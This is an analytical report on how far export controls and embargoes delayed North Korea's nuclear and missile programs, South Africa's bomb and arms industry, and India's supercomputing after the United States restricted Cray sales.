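North Korea's missile program began with the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile. In the usual account, Egypt sold North Korea a few Scuds around 1980, and North Korean engineers took them apart and flew copies in 1984. The German rocket engineer Markus Schiller has questioned this, because copying a missile so quickly from a few samples would be very hard. He thinks North Korea had much more Soviet help. If he is right, the program is a poor example of success without suppliers.

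The larger Nodong flew in 1993. By then, the collapse of the Soviet Union had left many missile engineers without regular pay. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of them at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea, though others may have got through. The later Musudan missile also has origins in Soviet technology, according to Spector.

Most of the Musudan missile's flight tests in 2016 failed. The following March, North Korea tested a new, more powerful engine on the ground. It launched its first intercontinental missile on July 4, 2017, and a larger one that November. In April 2023 it flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which crews can launch with less preparation. It unveiled another solid-fuel model, the Hwasong-20, in 2025.

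North Korea also learned to make machine tools, which cut metal parts to precise shapes, and modeled some of them on imported machines. By 2009 state propaganda was celebrating computer-controlled machine tools in song, and in January 2013 the UN Security Council sanctioned Ryonha, a leading North Korean maker. Making machine tools at home reduced what foreign suppliers could withhold, though North Korean missiles still contained foreign electronics.

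### Where did the 2017 engine come from?

The new engine appeared suddenly after a year of failures, so some analysts suspected that North Korea had bought it. In August 2017 Michael Elleman, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that it was a modified Soviet engine. He thought North Korea had probably obtained it through illegal channels in Russia or Ukraine within the previous two years. One possible source was a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, that had lost most of its Russian business.

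Ukraine denied supplying North Korea. Ukrainian officials said the factory had made such engines for rockets delivered to Russia and had stopped in 2001, so any stolen ones probably came from Russian stocks. US intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably make its own engines.

North Korea did seek help in Ukraine, where authorities caught two North Koreans photographing secret missile documents in 2011. But the case doesn't show that any other agent succeeded, and nobody has publicly proved that a finished engine crossed the border. North Korea could also have received drawings or advice years earlier and taken a long time to use them.

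The dispute affects how effective supplier denial appears to have been. If Elleman was right, North Korea was stuck until someone sold it a better engine, and denial had been working until then. If its engineers developed the engine themselves, denial was probably delaying them less.

### How sanctions attracted better middlemen

The best account of how North Korea bought parts comes from John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT. For three years they interviewed defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, whose job was to get round sanctions. They presented their findings at a Brookings Institution event in November 2016, recorded in *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016).

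They found that sanctions had attracted more capable middlemen. When sanctions made a sale riskier, private Chinese companies asked for a higher commission instead of refusing, and the higher commissions attracted companies that had not bothered with North Korean business before.

Suppose a trader charges North Korea $10,000 to obtain a $100,000 machine. New sanctions make the deal riskier, and the fee rises to $40,000. The higher fee may attract a larger firm with regular suppliers and a good reputation, and a foreign manufacturer is less likely to question that firm's order.

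These firms financed purchases themselves and hired other Chinese companies to handle transport. North Korea often paid only on delivery, so investigators had no early payment to notice. North Korean buyers, who had once made day trips across the border, moved to Chinese cities with their families, often with diplomatic credentials, and learned how the market worked.

Sanctions were only part of the reason better middlemen appeared. Park says the Chinese premier's visit to North Korea in October 2009 signaled to Chinese companies that trading with the country was acceptable. Foreign manufacturers were also opening plants in China, so buyers could find more advanced goods there. North Korea was selling coal at high prices and kept much of the money in China, where it could pay for parts. These changes would probably have attracted better middlemen even without the higher commissions.

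Defectors can also describe only the deals they knew about, but parts found in rocket debris support the general account. The South Korean navy recovered the first stage of a rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012. In Asia Society's *How North Korea Is 'Evolving' to Dodge Sanctions*, Park discusses Western parts that private Chinese firms had bought and that were found in such debris.

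North Korea's reliance on middlemen is also a weakness. The research group C4ADS counted only 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea from 2013 to 2016, against 67,163 that exported to South Korea, according to Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017). It argued that sanctions on a few well-chosen firms could therefore do a lot of damage. Park agrees that there are few important players. But Park and Walsh's findings suggest that high enough commissions would attract replacements, unless China itself punished them.

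### UN sanctions came after the first test

The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, as MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) recounts. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in those years.

| Year | Resolutions | Some of what they did |
|---|---|---|
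| 2006 | 1718 | Banned the nuclear and missile programs and began an arms embargo |
| 2009 | 1874 | Widened the embargo and set up a Panel of Experts |
| 2013 | 2087, 2094 | Added companies to the sanctions list and restricted banking and bulk cash |
| 2016 | 2270, 2321 | Widened the embargo again and restricted mineral exports |
| 2017 | 2356, 2371, 2375, 2397 | Banned coal exports and the hiring of North Korean workers, and capped fuel imports |

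On paper these measures are stricter than any supplier cartel's. Spector explains that the missile embargo uses the Missile Technology Control Regime's list but effectively bans every item on it, whereas the regime leaves each decision to the exporter. The embargo also binds every UN member, including China.

The resolutions cannot have delayed the first bomb, because the Security Council passed the earliest one in response to that bomb's test. Before 2006, North Korea faced the supplier cartels' ordinary rules and American and allied embargoes, which Washington had begun to relax in the late 1980s. Most of the heaviest economic measures came in 2016 and 2017, when the intercontinental missile was nearly ready or had already flown. Those measures may have slowed later progress, but no one has published an estimate of the delay.

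### Russia stops enforcing the embargo

The Panel of Experts published 20 reports on how states and companies broke the sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and the panel closed the next month. Russia had been getting North Korean arms since the previous autumn, and the panel had started to investigate the transfers.

The United States and ten allies or close partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to continue the work. It has no UN mandate, and Russia and China are not members. The Council's sanctions committee still exists, but it had no chair when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out, because Council members couldn't agree on who should lead which committee.

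The team's first report, in May 2025, covers the arms trade with Russia. One member state estimated that North Korea sent up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated only 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 soldiers.

In return, MSMT members say, Russia has supplied air defense systems, including at least one Pantsir vehicle, and jamming equipment. It has trained North Korean troops and delivered far more refined oil than the UN cap allows. It has also shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which improved their guidance. North Korea could hardly have bought this help through a trading company. Oil and money make the whole program easier to sustain, though none of this help provides bomb material.

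The missiles found in Ukraine also show that parts still reach North Korea despite the embargo. Conflict Armament Research, a British group, examined the remains of several and found recently made foreign components that had reached North Korea through distributors in other countries. Markings suggested that North Korea had built one in 2024, the same year it was fired.

The team's later reports are about money. The second, in October 2025, found that North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), is about North Koreans working abroad. The members' statement, FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, estimates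 their number at 35,600 to 101,280 and their 2025 earnings at $450 million to $800 million. Nearly all are in China and Russia, and the North Korean government takes nearly all their wages.

North Korea may not be able to spend everything it steals, and these wide ranges show how little outsiders can see. But even the lower amounts would pay for many expensive middlemen.

### Why the freeze delayed the bomb more than denial did

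By Hymans's dating, North Korea took 29 years to get a working bomb, or 26 if the weak 2006 test counts, while Pakistan took 18. The freeze lasted just over eight years, so without it North Korea might have finished in about the same time as Pakistan.

Denial seems to have delayed North Korea much less on the plutonium route. By 1994, 14 years after North Korea began by Hymans's count, it already had plutonium for at least two bombs. Israel, which got its reactor from France, took 15 years to get a weapon. A willing supplier might have saved North Korea two or three years of building, but probably not much more.

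By a rough estimate, the freeze delayed North Korea's first nuclear test by four to eight years. North Korea reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods in 2003 and tested a bomb about three years later. If it had reprocessed them in 1994 or 1995, the same schedule would have led to a test around 1998, eight years earlier. Eight years is probably too high, because its scientists could keep working on bomb design during the freeze, and without that time they might have needed longer after reprocessing. North Korea might also have had political reasons to wait.

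The freeze had an even larger effect on the size of the arsenal. The small reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. According to Braun and Chyba, the two unfinished reactors could have made enough for 30 to 50 a year, depending on how much fuel North Korea could reprocess. Five years at the lower rate would have produced enough plutonium for 150 bombs, well over twice SIPRI's estimate of the arsenal in 2026. North Korea's economy was collapsing in the 1990s, so it might never have finished the two reactors even without the freeze. But in 2004 the American visitors found the larger Yongbyon reactor in serious disrepair, and North Korea never completed it.

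The freeze worked better because it applied to equipment that North Korea already had. Suppliers could refuse to sell new parts, but they couldn't shut down a reactor that ran on local fuel. Only North Korea could do that, and it had to be given something in return. The suppliers' refusal to sell may have helped indirectly, since the deal included two power reactors that North Korea couldn't easily get elsewhere.

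The deal also had weaknesses. North Korea stepped up its enrichment research after signing it, according to Braun and Chyba, and bought from Khan during the freeze. Once it decided to leave the deal, it restarted the small reactor within months. The suppliers had some success against enrichment in 2003, when the authorities stopped a shipment of tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges. Since North Korea had a hall of 2,000 centrifuges by 2010, stopping the shipment might have delayed large-scale enrichment by a few years.

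The missiles took longer than in other countries that began by copying foreign designs.

| Country | First flew a copied missile | First full-range intercontinental test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1948 | 1957 | 9 |
| China | 1960 | 1980 | 20 |
| North Korea | 1984 | 2017 (fired steeply upward, to land nearby) | 33 |

North Korea took 13 years longer than China. Up to seven of those years can be explained by its promise not to test long-range missiles, which it kept from September 1999 to July 2006. That leaves about six for suppliers' refusals, famine, poverty and other causes. China also worked largely without foreign help after its split with the Soviet Union, so the comparison doesn't show how fast North Korea could have gone with willing suppliers. Still, it suggests that the promise not to test, like the promise not to run a reactor, delayed North Korea about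 as long as anything the suppliers did.

| Question | Nuclear bomb | Intercontinental missile |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | About 1980 | About 1980, with Scuds reportedly from Egypt |
| When did denial begin to bite? | No clear date; UN sanctions began only in October 2006 | No clear date; the missile regime began in 1987 and UN sanctions in 2006 |
| When did it reach its goal? | First test in October 2006; first clear success in 2009 | July 2017 |
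| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years; the dates suggest a few at most from denial, and four to eight from the freeze | None in years; perhaps several |
| What else slowed it? | The freeze of 1994 to 2002, and poverty | A pause in long-range tests from 1999 to 2006, famine, and failed designs |

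## What did South Africa manage to build under embargo?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and some of the world's best artillery under a UN arms embargo, but it could not build a modern fighter aircraft. Suppliers' refusals probably delayed its first bomb by two years at most. The refusals hurt the air force more, because only five countries had built high-performance jet engines and none of them wanted to be caught selling to South Africa.

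### The embargoes

In August 1963 the UN Security Council called on all states to stop selling arms to South Africa because of apartheid, the racial system through which a white minority ruled the country. Compliance was voluntary, and although Britain complied from 1964, other countries kept selling. The CIA's *South Africa* (1990) describes the last major deal, a $480 million package agreed in 1971 and completed in 1977, which included French Mirage fighters for assembly in South Africa.

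The UN Security Council made the embargo binding on November 4, 1977, with *Resolution 418*. It ordered all states to stop supplying arms and spare parts, grant no new manufacturing licenses, and give no help with nuclear weapons, but only asked them to review existing licenses. The Council widened the embargo in 1986 to cover some dual-use goods, such as four-wheel-drive vehicles, and ended it in May 1994, according to SIPRI.

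South Africa had 14 years' warning of the 1977 embargo. In 1961 alone, its companies obtained 127 licenses from Western firms to make military equipment, according to the CIA report *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989). In 1968 the government set up a state arms company, Armscor. The CIA later estimated that the weapons South Africa held in 1977 would not become obsolete for another 10 to 15 years.

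The United States also stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, Safari-1, in 1975 or 1976. Unlike the UN sanctions on North Korea, these measures came a few years before the country's first bomb, but well after South Africa had started work on enrichment.

### The bomb

South Africa made its bomb uranium at the Y-Plant, near Pretoria, using a process its own scientists had developed. The government secretly approved the project in 1967, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. The plant began operating in 1974. The full cascade was running by March 1977, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. The plant did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb until the second half of 1979, according to ISIS, an American institute that studies nuclear proliferation.

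Much of the foreign help came early and openly. In the 1950s and 1960s, South African nuclear staff trained in Europe and the United States, and the United States supplied the Safari-1 reactor. Critics of the apartheid government often claimed that the Y-Plant depended almost entirely on a German process, but ISIS thinks this is exaggerated because the South African parts were different and took years of trial and error to develop. Kemp credits German engineers with speeding up South Africa's centrifuge program, but the uranium for its bombs came from the Y-Plant, not from centrifuges.

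South Africa kept its later imports secret. It bought valves and instruments through indirect routes, and uninspected uranium gas from France. It couldn't buy seals for its compressors, but its engineers eventually solved that problem themselves. It also imported machine tools and furnaces for the weapons work. Most of these items weren't on nuclear control lists, though selling them to South Africa broke the sanctions.

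Israel's role in South Africa's nuclear weapons program is disputed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a CIA finding that the two countries had cooperated closely on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, which Israel has repeatedly denied. ISIS found that the available evidence was against significant Israeli help with the design. According to the Nuclear Museum, South Africa agreed to trade Israel 50 tons of uranium concentrate for 30 grams of tritium, which can make a bomb more powerful. But South Africa's work on using tritium never got beyond theory, so the trade didn't speed up the building of its six bombs.

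Without the embargo, South Africa might have built its first bomb slightly sooner. Its engineers had finished a device without its uranium core by mid-1977, then waited about two years for the uranium. A working enrichment plant from abroad could have removed that wait. But the embargo probably caused less than two years of delay, because few suppliers would have sold anyone an enrichment plant without inspections.

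France had some leverage as a supplier. In August 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South African officials later said they had planned only a trial run without weapons-grade uranium. France, which had a contract to supply two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town, warned of "grave consequences". South Africa then sealed the site but kept building the bomb.

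### Six bombs in ten years

After the first bomb in 1979, Armscor took over production. It finished its first device in April 1982, and the first one that met its own standards in August 1987. By the time the government canceled the program in 1989, Armscor had completed three more and made the core for a seventh.

Suppliers' refusals explain little of this slow pace. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the gas forced the Y-Plant to shut down, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. A plant bought abroad might have avoided this breakdown, since the Y-Plant used a process that nobody else had run. But Armscor then spent several years refining the weapon's design to meet very strict safety and reliability rules. It also made many parts itself to keep the program secret, and would probably have done so even if foreign companies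 had been willing to sell them.

South Africa also wanted only a few bombs. In July 1979 a government committee recommended building seven, and in 1985 the government limited the program to that number.

The American refusal to supply reactor fuel may have left the program with less uranium for bombs. The Y-Plant could have made enough for about one bomb a year, but ISIS says it never reached that rate because it was also making reactor fuel, some of it for Safari-1. The loss may have been small, since the Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the Safari-1 fuel came from uranium caught in the plant's filters, a by-product of its technical problems.

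Washington also pressed France to hold back fuel for Koeberg. The Wilson Center's *Advance Warning* recounts that in May 1981 the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked President Reagan to end the pressure and promised to warn him before any nuclear test. The dispute cost South Africa money but did not delay the Koeberg reactors, according to the archive.

Building the weapons took few people and little money. About 20 people did this work in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade, Armscor was spending 20 to 25 million rand a year on it, well under 1 percent of the official defense budget. That figure excludes the enrichment plant, which the Atomic Energy Corporation ran.

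### Guns and armored vehicles

In 1975 South African troops fighting in Angola found that Soviet-made artillery outranged their own, which prompted Armscor to develop the G-5 howitzer, according to the CIA's *South Africa* (1983). South Africa obtained plans from the Space Research Corporation, a Canadian company, in 1976, had a prototype in 1979, began production in 1982, and had the gun in service in 1983. In 1989 the CIA called the G-5 and its self-propelled version, the G-6, two of the best howitzers in the world.

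A buyer under no embargo could have had a similar gun sooner. A Belgian firm produced one in 1977, and an Austrian version followed in 1979. If South Africa could have bought either gun as soon as it appeared, it would have had one four to six years earlier. The real delay was probably shorter, because new guns take time to deliver.

Armscor used the same approach for most of its ground weapons. Its standard rifle was a slightly modified Israeli Galil, its Ratel infantry vehicle closely resembled a Belgian one, and its Olifant tank was a rebuilt British Centurion. Once South Africa had a design, it could make most of the weapon itself because it already had a steel industry, explosives factories that served its mines, and car assembly plants that dated from the 1930s.

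Armscor began exporting in 1982 and made large equipment sales to Iran, Iraq and Morocco. The value of its exports is uncertain. The CIA put the 1987 total at nearly $1 billion, but a year later accepted an Armscor spokesman's figure of about $225 million. Most sales were of items such as ammunition and spare parts, partly because few governments wanted to be seen with South African tanks.

South Africa still needed foreign suppliers for some equipment. In a study for SIPRI, Signe Landgren names France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of its military technology. Buyers used front companies and papers that gave false destinations. A Danish shipping firm arranged 19 illegal shipments of arms from Eastern and Western Europe between 1978 and 1980. In 1983 Danish officials at Copenhagen airport stopped a crate clearly marked "pistols", though the sender and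 the buyer both insisted they were trading parts for a furniture machine.

### Fighters over Angola

The war in Angola bore out what observers had expected of the binding embargo. The CIA recalled in 1983 that they had expected it to come too late to affect South Africa's ground forces, but thought it could hurt the country's supply of aircraft.

Under the embargo, South Africa built the Cheetah by fitting old Mirage IIIs with new wings and electronics. It looked much like the Kfir, Israel's modified Mirage, but it kept the old type of engine, which produced at most 15,900 pounds of thrust. The Soviet MiG-23s that Angolan and Cuban pilots flew were only about a sixth heavier and had 27,500 pounds of thrust. According to the CIA, the South African air force kept its Cheetahs out of the fighting because of this disadvantage.

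The Mirage F1, South Africa's best fighter, fought in 1987 and 1988. Angolan MiGs carried newer missiles that could hit an aircraft from any direction, and one of them badly damaged an F1. In mid-1988 MiGs also reached the Calueque dam undetected, bombed it and killed South African soldiers.

Better engines were the hardest thing to get. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had successfully built high-performance ones. The embargo left South Africa with the Atar, a French engine from the 1960s that it had first assembled under license and could still make. In 1990 the CIA expected even South Africa's planned new fighter to start out with an improved Atar.

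South Africa probably could not have built a modern aircraft engine even without the embargo. Sweden, Italy and Brazil all used foreign engines in the combat aircraft they built. South Africa's manufacturing output was $13 billion in 1986, compared with $120 billion in France. Largely because apartheid gave most of the population a poor education, only 9 percent of its workers were skilled, compared with an average of 33 percent in other industrialized countries.

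Unlike South Africa, Sweden could buy its engines. Without the embargo, South Africa could also have bought complete fighters from France, as it had before. If it first needed better fighters in 1987 and couldn't openly buy them until 1994, the embargo made its air force wait at least seven years. That figure overstates the embargo's effect, because the threat from Angola had faded well before 1994.

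### A rocket from Israel

Long-range rockets are also hard to build, but South Africa had more success finding a supplier. In March 1989 the CIA thought South Africa's prospects for new missiles were poor. The country had not managed to make the solid fuel that long-range missiles need, and its electronics industry couldn't make parts for advanced guidance systems. Ten months later, with more information about foreign help, the CIA expected South Africa to produce ballistic missiles with ranges over 500 kilometers by 1995.

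Most of that help seems to have come from Israel, which had been cooperating with South Africa on ballistic missiles since the early 1980s. The Nuclear Museum says an earlier exchange of military technology between the two countries included a modified Israeli Jericho II missile. South Africa also built and tested launchers for a space program and planned to base its nuclear missiles on them, BusinessTech reports. It had no nuclear warheads by the time it gave up the rocket, which Spector dates to 1994.

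Israel could share its missile technology, but it had no modern jet engine of its own to sell. The Lavi, a fighter that Israel designed and then canceled, was supposed to use an American-designed engine. The CIA also doubted that Israel would sell its most advanced guided weapons, because many Western systems contained American technology and Israel would not want to lose access to it. American influence over Israel was therefore most effective at keeping technology from South Africa where Israel itself still depended on the United States.

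In March 1987 Israel announced that it would sign no new weapons development contracts with South Africa, and it later said it had strictly kept to this. The CIA reported in 1989 that the two countries' arms industries still had a well-established relationship. Both statements could be true, since the announcement covered only new contracts.

### The price of going without

No published estimate gives the embargo's total cost. In 1987 a senior Armscor official said South Africa could obtain any military technology it needed, but usually had to pay extra, and in US dollars. He was too optimistic about jet engines. Weapons made at home were also expensive, because South Africa needed so few of them. Replacing its whole tank fleet would have taken only about 250 tanks, so each would have carried a large share of the development cost.

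The embargo may have affected South Africa's decisions more than its arms production. The CIA judged that military weaknesses, along with the war's rising death toll and expense, were main reasons South Africa accepted a peace settlement in 1988. Cuba then agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. That removed much of the official reason for having a nuclear bomb, which was to pressure Western governments into helping if Soviet-backed forces attacked.

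F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, and by then the bombs were an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. He ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Workers had melted down all the bomb uranium by September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government also destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online, and didn't tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

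Isolation was probably not a reliable way to disarm South Africa. In the 1970s it had helped convince the country's leaders that nobody would defend them, which was one of their reasons for wanting a bomb. The end of the Cold War and the coming end of apartheid probably mattered more to de Klerk's decision to give up the bomb than any shortage of parts.

| Question | Nuclear bomb | G-5 howitzer | Modern fighter |
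|---|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | 1974, by Hymans's count; the enrichment project began in 1967 | 1976, with the foreign plans | About 1987 |
| When did denial begin to bite? | 1975 or 1976, when the United States stopped supplying reactor fuel | No clear date; the embargo became binding in November 1977 | November 1977, though the effects showed mainly in the fighting of 1987 and 1988 |
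| When did it reach its goal? | Late 1979 | 1983 | Not by January 1990, when it was still being designed |
| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years; the dates suggest two at most | None in years; the dates suggest at most four to six | None in years; the dates suggest a wait of at least seven for better aircraft |
| What else slowed it? | An untried enrichment process | Time to adapt the foreign design | Too few engineers, a small industry, and budget cuts |

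## Did refusing India a Cray set back its supercomputing?

American export controls delayed some Indian scientists by a few years, but they probably helped India start building its own supercomputers. The refusal was only partial, because India did buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray in 1988, though a smaller one than it had wanted. Washington then stalled over a second until India gave up in 1992. By then Indian engineers had built a substitute from hundreds of small imported chips, each far too slow for the supercomputer rules to cover, whereas South Africa never found a similar substitute for a jet engine.

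### What India asked for and what it got

In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi told President Reagan in New York that India needed a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The climate scientist Jagadish Shukla tells the story in a memoir discussed on Magzter. Reagan agreed, although his National Security Council and other agencies tried to dissuade him.

Weather forecasters need fast computers because a late forecast is useless. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, or over six days.

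The machine could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it against Pakistan. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of talks.

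India had few other suppliers to turn to. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study of computer export controls, explains that the United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to regulate supercomputer exports jointly, which made them a supplier cartel of two. A minister told the Lok Sabha (1985) that the Soviet Union had agreed to supply India with supercomputers and had mentioned no conditions on their use. But the best computer the Soviet Union mass-produced, the Elbrus-2, had a top speed of 94 megaflops (million arithmetic operations per second), while the Cray-1 of 1976 could reach 160.

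In March 1987 Reagan wrote to Gandhi that the safeguards were satisfactory (National Security Archive, 1987), but the two governments still had to agree on a model. India wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, while Washington would release only the single-processor X-MP/14. India accepted the smaller machine that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

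An Indian minister assured parliament that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). Gandhi sounded less satisfied in his reply to Reagan, where he hoped the computer would "be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987). India signed the contract on May 5, 1988, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988).

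The computer went to the national weather forecasting center in New Delhi. People involved in the purchase told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994, and Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research. The conditions seem to have worked, since the Times of India complained in 1992 that Indian engineers had been unable to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a fighter aircraft and missiles.

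India may even have got its upgrade. In a later newspaper report, *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, Ahmed calls the center's machine an XMP-216. In Cray's numbering, that would be a two-processor model like the one Washington had originally refused.

India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) opened in August 1988, three months after India signed the contract for a Cray. Many Indians remember the episode differently. *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar 2019), a summary of an engineer's talk, says that India set up C-DAC when America denied it a Cray for weather forecasting.

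The popular version has some basis, because India decided in 1987, while still waiting for the Cray, to build its own supercomputer. In the survey *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, Patnaik, a computer scientist in Bangalore, attributes the decision mainly to delays in getting the Cray and a belief that India had the talent to do without one.

### The Cray that never arrived

The popular version also fits a second purchase better. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered a $10 million Cray, which the company built in about 1990. The Bush administration then argued for two years over how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and India pulled out in December 1992. Auerbach (1993) reported in a Washington Post article, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, that the computer was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory and was used only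 for testing spare parts. Its technology was 11 years old, and nobody else wanted it.

Washington never formally refused this sale, but the delay had the same effect for the institute. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned against such exports, said that India's having to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". Lisa Kjaer of Cray complained that the government had created a competitor for American companies. She had lost a sale and was not neutral, but India was by then selling its own supercomputers abroad.

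### A supercomputer made of small chips

C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees (about $12 million, roughly the price of one Cray) to deliver a computer with a top speed of 1,000 megaflops. The team started almost from scratch, at a time when India's most powerful computers had top speeds below 10 megaflops.

A Cray got its speed from one or a few very fast processors, which India couldn't make. C-DAC instead connected many slow ones to work in parallel. To forecast the weather, engineers might divide a map of India into 256 squares and assign each to a processor. The processors calculate at the same time, then send their results to the processors handling neighboring squares, because the wind in one square soon reaches the next.

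C-DAC used imported transputers as its processors. These chips, made by the British company Inmos, had built-in connections to other chips. Patnaik says C-DAC developed everything else itself and "only the chips were imported", but India had no factory that could have made them.

The controls didn't prevent this because processors well below the limit could be combined to exceed it. In 1991 the United States and Japan set the lower limit for a supercomputer at 195 on a new scale, whose units Goodman and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to megaflops. One transputer could manage 4.25 megaflops, so about 46 together would reach the limit. In August 1991 C-DAC delivered its first full machine, the PARAM 8000, on time and within budget. It had 256 transputers, and its speed on paper was about five times the limit.

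Goodman and colleagues found transputers in Russian and Chinese machines too, and concluded that a country could build advanced computers without a strong chip industry. They warned that export controls could collapse if the computer industry moved from specialized machines to ordinary parts that anyone could buy and combine.

India still depended on foreign suppliers, but now it needed ordinary chips, which were much harder to withhold than a Cray. When transputers proved too weak in 1992, C-DAC switched to the i860, an American chip made by Intel. Sixteen of these did about as much useful work as 256 transputers.

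### Four other laboratories

The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore built a parallel computer before C-DAC did. Its four-processor Flosolver was running in 1986, before Washington had approved any Cray sale to India. Engineers there built it because their old American mainframe was too slow to calculate airflow around aircraft. India would probably have built parallel computers without the Cray dispute, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

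In February 1988 the government department that was buying the weather Cray also commissioned a parallel computer, CHIPPS, from India's telecommunications laboratory. CHIPPS was intended partly for weather forecasting and was supposed to sustain 200 megaflops.

The two other projects were at laboratories that did the kind of work Washington feared. In August 1988, a defense research group in Hyderabad began developing its PACE computer for aircraft design. A version with 128 processors from the American company Motorola delivered only a little over 30 megaflops. The group then designed its own arithmetic chip, which more than doubled each processor's speed.

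The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, was still using outdated Norwegian computers in 1992. Its scientists estimated that they needed a sustained 200 megaflops. They discussed getting a machine from C-DAC but decided to build their own, called ANUPAM, from standard circuit boards with Intel chips. The first version had eight processors and reached 52 megaflops on a standard test. A later version with 24 processors exceeded 160 megaflops on an airflow problem.

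Five groups in India were working on similar machines, so they probably duplicated a lot of effort. But this also meant that India would still have had a supercomputer if any one project had failed.

### How good was PARAM?

The PARAM 8000's top speed of 1,000 megaflops assumed that every processor was busy all the time. In real use, processors wait for one another's results, and some parts of a problem can't be divided. Patnaik reports that the machine sustained 100 to 200 megaflops, or 10 to 20 percent of its theoretical peak. At its best, then, it did about as much real work in 1991 as a Cray-1 could do in theory in 1976. (The Cray-1 fell short of its own peak too, so this is a little unfair to PARAM.)

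Another problem was that scientists had to divide up programs written for a single processor before PARAM could run them well. C-DAC trained over 200 scientists and engineers and gave them a lot of help dividing up their programs. Its engineers spent more than 300 person-years on the first two PARAM models.

The PARAM prototype had only 64 transputers, with a combined peak of about 270 megaflops. The popular claim that PARAM was the second-fastest computer in the world is based on the prototype supposedly coming second at a show in Zurich in 1990, which would at most have made it second among the machines there. Patnaik says more modestly that it was comparable to the parallel computers being developed in Europe.

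Another common claim is that PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had tried to buy. It appears in Auerbach's article, in reference to the latest PARAM in 1993. Goodman and colleagues give that model a peak of 1,500 megaflops with 64 processors. If this was 28 times the Cray's speed, the Cray managed only about 54 megaflops, which isn't plausible because the much older Cray-1 had a peak three times as high. Auerbach also prices a PARAM at $350,000 and a basic Cray at $10 million, a ratio of almost 29, so the figure may have begun as a price comparison.

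PARAM's real advantage was its low price. By 1993 C-DAC had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia, and India had become a secondary supplier of supercomputers. India was also free to use its own machines in its nuclear program, which it couldn't do with the Cray it used for weather forecasting.

Auerbach notes that even the latest PARAM was far less powerful than the best Crays, and India's machines didn't catch up with American ones over the next few years. Patnaik compares a 16-processor PARAM 9000, which peaked at 960 megaflops, with a 16-processor machine from the American company Silicon Graphics, which peaked at 5,760. C-DAC had planned a design capable of a million megaflops, or one teraflops, by 1998. Frontline's *Towards teraflops* reports that about ten years after C-DAC's founding, it had reached a tenth of that with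 the PARAM 10000.

### American controls loosen

Washington soon became more willing to sell. In February 1994 it raised the speed at which export rules treated a computer as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second. The same year, IBM installed a 1,400-megaflop computer at an Indian institute known for missile work, with a license from the Commerce Department. In 1997 IBM upgraded it to 5,800 megaflops, apparently illegally, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. Outlook India reported that Cray had also returned and was cutting its prices to win Indian customers.

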